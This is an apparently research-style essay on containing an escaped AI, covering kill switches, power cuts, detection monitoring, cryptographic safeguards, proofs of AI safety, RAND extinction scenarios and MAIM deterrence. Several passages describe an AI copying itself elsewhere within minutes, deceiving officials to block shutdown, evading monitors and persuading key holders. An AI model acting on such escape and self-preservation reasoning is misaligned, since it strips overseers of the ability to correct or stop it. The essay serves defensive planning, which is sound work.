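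Backup power is a serious obstacle, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. In two recent events, they kept running after losing their grid connection. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, in July 2026, the department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their own generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning. Generators eventually run out of fuel, but the table of copying times suggests that an AI with a fast connection might need only minutes to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if a company refuses to act, a court order is more realistic than an order to the power company, though courts take time as well.

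Officials would also have to find the building where the AI is running. A company needs an enormous data centre to train a leading model, but it can run the finished model on far less hardware, so there are many more places to search. A capable AI could make the search harder by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point out that if several steps failed together, the cause might be the AI itself, since an AI that wanted to survive would try to make them fail.

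They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order the cut. Vermeer's rogue AI is such a system, so adding power cuts to his list would not have changed his result. A power cut could be useful earlier, while the AI is still in one or two known places.

### Plans agreed in advance

Preparation is a more serious omission, because Vermeer's rule about acting alone follows from the assumption that governments and companies have made no agreements beforehand. He says such agreements might make other options available. For example, backbone companies could agree on when to withdraw their routes, and nuclear powers on how to warn one another.

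In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji list what officials would need to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Officials could settle much of this in advance with a list of contacts, clear legal powers, a way to communicate without the internet and regular practice, and only finding the source of the incident has to wait for the emergency.

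Checking that a shutdown has worked can be difficult. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. If someone stops the agent, the payment may still go through. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may also have to block network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

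Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and include too little about how to stop it.

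The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, and it is a reason not to rely on a national switch, but it does not show that a switch would be useless when the AI is running in Britain.

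A switch built into the chips might reach further. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. If the authorities withdrew the licences, a rogue AI would lose those chips even if nobody knew where they were. But every country with access to advanced chips would have to take part, and the AI could keep using older chips without the mechanism. The licensing system would also become a very attractive target, because anyone who took it over could switch off other people's AI, including systems used for defence.

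All these plans depend on somebody noticing the problem early. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to catch each one. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks for this test, so they may have been harder to spot than most real misbehaviour, though a capable rogue AI would also try to avoid detection.

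Vermeer's last conclusion is that if nobody can cure such a crisis, preventing it is all-important. This is sound for an AI that has already spread around the world. It is less clear what it implies about spending, because there is a stage between an escape and a global emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, that people then have an 80 per cent chance of failing to stop it before it spreads, and that emergency measures after that fail 95 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is:

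0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 7.6 per cent

Doubling the success rate of the emergency measures, from 5 to 10 per cent, would reduce the total only to 7.2 per cent. If better plans for an early shutdown cut the 80 per cent to 40, the total would fall to 3.8 per cent, the same as if developers halved the chance of an escape. So Vermeer is right that his three measures are a poor substitute for prevention, but preparing to stop an AI in its first hours could reduce the risk as much as preventing some escapes. It might also be cheaper, since much of the work consists of legal powers, contact lists and practice. Vermeer did not compare different methods of prevention, so his study does not show how much any of them would reduce the chance of an escape.

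## Safeguards built on physical and mathematical limits

Fighting an escaped AI with emergency measures would mean outwitting an opponent that might be cleverer than people are. A safeguard based on a law of nature would avoid this weakness, because intelligence cannot change the law. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) propose that defenders could build reliable safeguards on limits in computation, information theory and physics. They present this as a hypothesis to test. They do not expect perfect protection, and would accept a safeguard that blocked an attack, or slowed and exposed it so that people had time to respond. RAND, where both work, still treats the question as open. Its AGI centre asks in *Planning and Preparedness* what safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent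 system.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and might be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. But the limits may be far above anything people can do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI would not have to solve impossibly hard problems to beat people, since a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in results. A limit therefore helps defenders only where they can ensure that an attack would have to exceed it to succeed.

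### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow their method from engineers who secure ordinary computer systems. These engineers write a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker can do, and then combine basic tools such as ciphers into procedures that people can follow. In RAND's example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan gains an ability, Alice and Bob add a layer of protection.

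At first AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice moves hers to a device with no network connection. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that might reveal the key to a good enough listener, so she shields the device with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. AIvan might then attack the mathematics. Much of the internet's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. Finally AIvan invents new physics, and they turn to the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key as long as the message.

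### The energy needed to try every key

Before that last step, Alice and Bob rely on AIvan being unable to guess a fairly short key. Many modern ciphers use a key of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1, which gives 2²⁵⁶ or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even counting through them would take an enormous amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, as *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) sets it out, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

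Q = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. An ordinary counter erases at least one bit whenever it moves to the next number. Suppose it runs at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space:

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 3 × 0.693 × (1.2 × 10⁷⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use its whole output for nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years, and the Sun has about 5 × 10⁹ years left. AIvan would probably find the key about halfway through, but he would also have to test each key, and real machines are much less efficient. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as far beyond what current hardware achieves.

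Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, would have no such minimum, although nobody has built a large one that comes close to this ideal. Even with such a computer, AIvan would run out of time. If every atom in the Earth (about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰) tested a billion keys a second, the search would still take 28 billion years, twice the age of the universe.

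Quantum search would help AIvan much more. Grover's algorithm would let a quantum computer find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. At Landauer's minimum energy per step, the search would use only 10¹⁶ joules, less than the world's electricity consumption in an hour. But the steps have to run one after another. At a billion steps a second they would take 10²² years, and a million quantum computers working together would be only a thousand times faster than one. A 256-bit key would therefore remain secure, but one such machine could find a 128-bit key in less than 600 years, and a million of them could find it in about seven months.

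None of these figures matters if an AI finds a shortcut that avoids trying the keys. Nobody has proved that any cipher with a short, reusable key is free of shortcuts, and AI is getting better at the relevant mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-made candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles become exponentially harder as they grow. These refutations are not accepted proofs, and even a correct one might leave ciphers intact. Still, it would be unwise to base a defence against superintelligence on a conjecture, and the one-time pad's secrecy doesn't depend on one.

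### Why no intelligence can break a one-time pad

Alice numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key letter to each letter of her message, going back to A after Z. Suppose AIvan intercepts QQDMDB. These are three of the possible explanations:

| Message | Key that turns it into QQDMDB |
|---|---|
| ATTACK | QXKMBR |
| DEFEND | NMYIQY |
| PICNIC | BIBZVZ |

Every six-letter message has exactly one such key. If AIvan tries all 308,915,776 keys, he will get every six-letter combination once, with nothing to tell him which one Alice sent. She chose the key at random, so the chance of producing QQDMDB was 1 in 26⁶ whatever her message was. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, then gives:

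P(message | QQDMDB) = P(message) × P(QQDMDB | message) ÷ P(QQDMDB) = P(message)

The last two probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. If AIvan thought an attack was 90 per cent likely, he still thinks so. More intelligence or computing power cannot help him, because the intercepted text contains no information about which six-letter message Alice sent. The American mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s.

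The proof requires a key that is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If Alice uses a key twice, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. During the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice, which let American codebreakers read enough of the traffic to help expose Klaus Fuchs, a spy in the Manhattan Project.

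The pad also hides only the content of a message. AIvan can see that Alice sent Bob six letters, and if he correctly guesses that they mean ATTACK, he can alter them so that Bob reads DEFEND. Alice can prevent this by adding a check number calculated with more secret random digits. AIvan could forge that number only by luck. New mathematics would not help him read the message or forge the check number. New physics might, if it let him read the key through the walls of the Faraday cage.

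### The person who holds the key

AIvan could more easily get the message from Alice by bribing or threatening her, or by pretending to be Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around the security system. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They also suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among them.

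Alice could divide her key among five people by giving four of them random strings of letters and giving the fifth the result of subtracting all four strings from the key. Any four people together would know nothing about the key, for the same reason that AIvan learns nothing from QQDMDB. If AIvan has an independent 50 per cent chance of persuading each person, his chance of persuading all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, at least one person refuses and may report him.

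But if one of the five dies or loses a piece, the key is lost. Alice could use a scheme in which any three pieces are enough, but AIvan's chance would then rise to 50 per cent. The five decisions may not be independent, since one convincing forged order from their employer might fool all five.

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky tested whether a single guard could keep an AI contained. He played the AI and tried, by typing messages, to persuade another person to let him out. He often, but not always, succeeded. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can study what worked. The games suggest that one guard is too few, but they don't show how many would be enough against something more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

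### Whether anyone can prove that an AI is harmless

Guards would matter less if developers could prove beforehand that an AI was harmless, but mathematical limits apply to defenders too. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can decide for every possible AI whether it will harm people. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could use it to write another program that ran the test on itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted.

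The proof that no general test for harm exists takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore shows whether T stops. Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

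The same method rules out a general test for almost any question about what programs do. Mathematicians call this result Rice's theorem, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the theorem also rules out a general test for superintelligence, so people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

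However, the proof rules out only a test that works for every program, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is harmless, and anyone can check it. Engineers have proved that a complete operating system does what its design requires. Defenders could also use a test that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. No theorem rules out such a test, though it would reject many harmless programs.

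Alfonseca and colleagues expected part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on data as complex as the world, so checking it would mean checking every program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and reach a similar conclusion. They want developers to build alignment into the design from the start, including a guarantee that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps.

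I think CSER is right about the theorem, but its solution would sacrifice much of the usefulness of today's AI agents, which comes largely from writing and running new programs. The models behind these agents consist of billions of numbers that nobody chose for ease of checking. A proof of safety would also need an exact definition of harm, and it is hard to see how such a definition could cover bad advice or a persuasive lie.

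The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers. A program that blocks all other output could be short enough to verify, and checking it would be easier than checking the AI. The AI would still be useful, since twenty such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities. But it could still mislead its owners, because verifying the program would not show whether the answers were true.

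### What an AI would need to kill everyone

Limits on physical resources can also protect people from an AI that has escaped. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, examines whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or by changing the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they began with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove it.

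The RAND researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to wipe out humanity. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. A nuclear war would still be a catastrophe. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the researchers thought an AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used: a government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive the people who make them or break into the control systems. Governments can keep AI out of these decisions, check each warning against independent sensors and keep launch systems off open networks.

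The RAND team found disease harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill 99.99994 per cent of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people to leave only 5,000. The team thought a combination of germs might come close, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They could not say whether this was likely and did not rule it out. Defenders could make such an attack harder by controlling access to dangerous germs and laboratory equipment, and by detecting outbreaks early enough for people to isolate themselves.

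Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough to kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some industrial gases containing fluorine trap more than 20,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so 300 million tonnes of them would equal about 150 years of present carbon dioxide emissions. An AI would have to hide a very large chemical industry to make that much. The world mines only about nine million tonnes a year of fluorspar, the main source of fluorine, so inspectors could watch the mines as well as the factories.

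The RAND team found that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of the necessary physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

Defenders would need to deny an AI only one of these. The last is probably the hardest for it to obtain today. If it killed the people who run its power stations before it had robots to replace them, it would soon shut down. That protection will weaken as companies automate mines, factories and repairs, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

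*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people. The comparison is rough, because Germany also had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the country. But the general point is right, and it makes RAND's study much less reassuring, because an AI that had gained control could kill the remaining people later, by any method and at any speed.

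### Hardening society

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to protect infrastructure with safeguards like those used in cryptography. Otto Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, thinks hardening society in this way would be very difficult but worth trying. Hardening would protect people no matter who was running the AI, including a careless user of an open-weight model.

Barten doubts that the proposed safeguards are strong enough. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their control systems had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried it in on a memory stick. If human attackers could do that, a superintelligence should be able to do it too. A Faraday cage also stops blocking signals reliably if somebody opens the door.

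Scale is another difficulty. Barten imagines an AI that kills one per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, to frighten the rest into obedience. To prevent this, defenders would have to secure weapons, food, water, chemical plants, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars in every country. That work would take years, and few governments would pay for it unless they believed in the danger.

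He would start by giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and infrastructure, and by requiring more of those people to agree before anyone can use them. Researchers would also track how good AI is becoming at manipulation, hacking and acquiring weapons. These modest steps would also make ordinary terrorism and sabotage harder.

A harder objection is that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they have not thought of. RAND studied three known ways of killing people, and a superintelligence might find a fourth. One reader of the Observatory's article reasonably asked for an example, but failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exists. A careful military planner in 1935 would not have listed the atomic bomb as a threat, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

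The one-time pad is unusual because it does not depend on such a list. Shannon's proof covers every way of working out the message from the intercepted text, including methods that nobody has invented. No similar proof covers a water supply or a human body, but defenders can prepare for damage to these without knowing its cause, through measures such as stored food, spare electrical transformers, hand pumps and hospitals that can run without a network. RAND calls investments "no regret" if they are worth making whether or not a new danger appears. These preparations would not stop a superintelligence, but they would mean it had to do more damage to make people give in, and they would also be useful after a bad storm.

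## Deterrence by threat of sabotage, and what rivals know of each other's aims

Stored food and spare transformers would help a country only after something had gone wrong, so its government might prefer to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments can do this by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

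The name copies mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the attack would come much earlier, while the dangerous machine was still in development.

### Why a state would attack a rival's project

Suppose one country is close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the machine, it may gain a decisive advantage, and if it loses control, the machine endangers everybody. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. The country knows this, so it should expect an attack and decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the United States and China are already close to this situation, and that they need no treaty as long as both recognise it.

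They were partly answering the US-China Commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project to race to AGI. They thought China was unlikely to stand by while the United States built a superintelligence in a desert compound that satellites could watch. They also rejected a voluntary pause, because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause.

MAIM works only if AI projects are easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports the last point. With the access that the company's own agents gained then, a foreign intelligence service might have quietly damaged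 a training run.

### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. The last column of this table adds what the other side would probably see.

| Step | Example | What the target would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages | Probably nothing |
| Secret sabotage | Spoiling training data, or making chips fail more often | A disappointing model, or more breakdowns than usual |
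| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's power supply | A shutdown that somebody clearly caused |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power station | An act of war |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening other targets | War, or the threat of it |

Secret sabotage might slow a project without deterring anyone, because a threat can only influence people who know about it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage hard to recognise. A laboratory might also mistake its own bug for sabotage and blame a foreign government, which would have no good way to prove its innocence.

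To keep MAIM from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to explain in advance the steps by which it would escalate. Governments would build large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless groups, and improve their cyberattacks so that they wouldn't need missiles for sabotage. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. Governments would also allow inspections, to prevent attacks on data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

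### When an attack pays

A government thinking about an attack has to estimate four things: the chance *p* that the rival's project will bring a decisive advantage, the chance *q* that sabotage will stop it, the loss *L* if the rival succeeds, and the cost *C* of attacking, including any retaliation. The attack pays if:

p × q × L > C

Suppose the loss is 100, the cost is 10 and sabotage has an even chance of working. Sabotage is then worthwhile if *p* is greater than 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.2.

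Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether *p* is above or below one in five. It is the chance that the project will produce a superintelligence well before anyone else, multiplied by the chance that such a lead would be decisive. Estimates of 40 and 50 per cent give a *p* of 20 per cent. Forecasters disagree by decades about the timing alone. If four intelligence analysts put *p* at 5, 15, 25 and 40 per cent, their average is about 21 per cent and the government attacks, but without the highest estimate the average would be 15 per cent and it would wait.

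The risk of losing control strengthens the case for attacking. A government might see a 10 per cent chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and a 15 per cent chance that the rival's machine will escape control. Neither risk alone would justify an attack, but if both outcomes are equally bad, the combined 25 per cent risk would.

A threshold of 20 per cent is still a very weak safety standard. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, when asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, said three in a million. The rival in the example would tolerate a risk more than 60,000 times as high before it attacked.

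Different assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | *q* | *L* | *C* | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 20 per cent |
| The rival has protected its data centres | 0.25 | 100 | 10 | 40 per cent |
| The attacker could soon catch up by copying the rival's model | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 per cent |
| The rival would probably retaliate with missiles | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 80 per cent |
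| The attacker uses cheap, secret sabotage | 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 3 per cent |

All these numbers are invented, but the last row suggests that states might start secret sabotage long before they were seriously afraid. Missiles would make sense only to a government that was nearly certain of the danger.

### No clear line

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion by which a rival could decide when to attack. Recursive improvement is the best candidate, but it happens gradually. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research by August 2026, and it is hard to see why China should attack at 26 per cent rather than at 20 or 35. A builder could exploit this by moving in small steps. Even the 500-fold jump in computing that Berg and Ho imagined is only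 about nine doublings, and each might look like ordinary growth.

Delaney also gives replies to this objection, drawing partly on an answer to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. A vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. A state could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate before it escalated.

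These replies are convincing for the lower steps of the ladder, where a misunderstanding might cost a few weeks of training, but weaker for missiles. Mazarr, of RAND, warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that cyberattacks should make missiles unnecessary. But if a cyberattack failed, the attacker would have to accept the rival's progress or move up the ladder.

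### What outsiders can see, and when

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is running, so a rival would depend on espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that such intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

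Better information can make an attack less likely even if the danger is real. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the other numbers are as before. The expected gain from attacking now is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5

If the government waits a year and then knows for certain whether the project is dangerous, it can attack only if it needs to:

0.3 × (0.5 × 100 − 10) = 12

Waiting is clearly better if the answer arrives in time. But suppose the rival spends the year moving its computers underground, so that *q* falls to 0.2. Waiting is then worth only 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 − 10) = 3, and the government does better by attacking before the work is finished. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortified data centres and worry that even a rumour of one could cause alarm.

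Copying creates a similar problem. A data centre takes a long time to replace, but a finished model is a file, and a fast connection can send even a large one elsewhere in minutes. An attacker who waited until training ended could destroy the data centre and still leave working copies. Sabotage is therefore most useful during training, when even the developers do not know how capable the model will be. Tests after training would give the rival much better evidence, but by then it might be too late to act. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

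Inspections could help, but inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules. Both governments would then have to trust the AI, and neither would want to use one the other had built.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so any inspection thorough enough to be useful would expose too much. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them separate hardware. This might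 help inspectors identify an AI weapon, but a company training a general model for sale could still end up with a superintelligence.

### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The United States is the leader in his version, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
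2. China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months, but his second claim already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. The remaining 17 per cent or so is the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down, which could mean war. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM has a fair chance of working should also expect a considerable chance that it will fail violently.

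History gives some support to both sides of the second claim. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet worm later sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

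China might also decide that it does not need to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. It would want to spy on American laboratories rather than damage them. Delaney counters that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might fall behind even with the same model. He also notes that supporters of MAIM may not want laboratories to have the best security, because rivals need to see what they are doing. That conflicts with one of the main arguments for a national project, that it would keep Chinese spies out.

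### Whether superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence

The first claim depends on what a country with superintelligence could do to one with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not end the nuclear stalemate. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, without having tested the plan in reality. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off every network. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in or sending it into a port on an uncrewed submarine.

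Fearon wrote about AGI, and a superintelligence might find methods he did not consider. Still, a leader who accepted his argument would set *p* close to zero and have little reason to attack. His argument doesn't cover a machine that escapes its makers, because a rogue AI might have no cities to lose. The fear of losing control, which the two governments share, could therefore outlast the fear of conquest.

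Leaders act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. Mueller stresses that a government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to win. RAND uses exercises to study how officials might judge an AI crisis. Besides Robot Insurgency, the series includes Cyber Surprise, which Girven mentions, and Two Moonshots. Smith and colleagues explain that in each exercise, a simulated national security adviser helps the players work out what the crisis means for the United States. In Robot Insurgency, the players' response depended mostly on whom they blamed.

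Contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing is itself dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. The race in 2026 is fast but not open, which is the worst combination on either view.

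### What China wants

China's government has not said publicly that it is trying to build a superintelligence, and American experts disagree about its aims. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than Americans to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence.

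If China mainly wants useful AI, it has less reason to sabotage anyone. But if Chinese leaders doubted that superintelligence was possible and then learned that an American company was close to building it, they would have very little time to decide how to respond.

*Red Kraken*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, takes a more hostile view. It treats a speech by President Xi Jinping in July 2026 as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. In it, Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI. That could mean writing the rules and supplying most countries with cheap models, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

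On 21 July the same think tank ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent's developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent may be a good guide to how China hacks, but we cannot learn from those records whether Chinese leaders want a superintelligence.

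American politicians speak more confidently about China's progress than about its aims. Defense One (2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul said "we know China is three to five months behind us", a lead he thought was not very long. His figure roughly agrees with the British estimate that Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive if progress stays steady, but it might be during an intelligence explosion.

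### What the United States appears to want

The American government publishes more about its plans, but a foreign reader could easily misread them. When the head of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office spoke of securing military superiority with "sovereign Super Intelligence", he meant AI in general. A reader who took the term in its older sense would think he was announcing the kind of project that rivals should sabotage under MAIM.

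The confusion has already reached the foreign press. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with China on "SI" in November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, explained the abbreviation as "superintelligence". Intelligence services will be more careful than Sputnik's editors, but a new name that makes *p* look higher is still a poor idea when a difference of a few percentage points might lead to an attack.

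President Trump has shown no wish to slow AI development. On 19 November he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials can read these recommendations too, although they come only from a think tank.

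### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. After their summit in Washington in September, China announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

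The United States and China did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.
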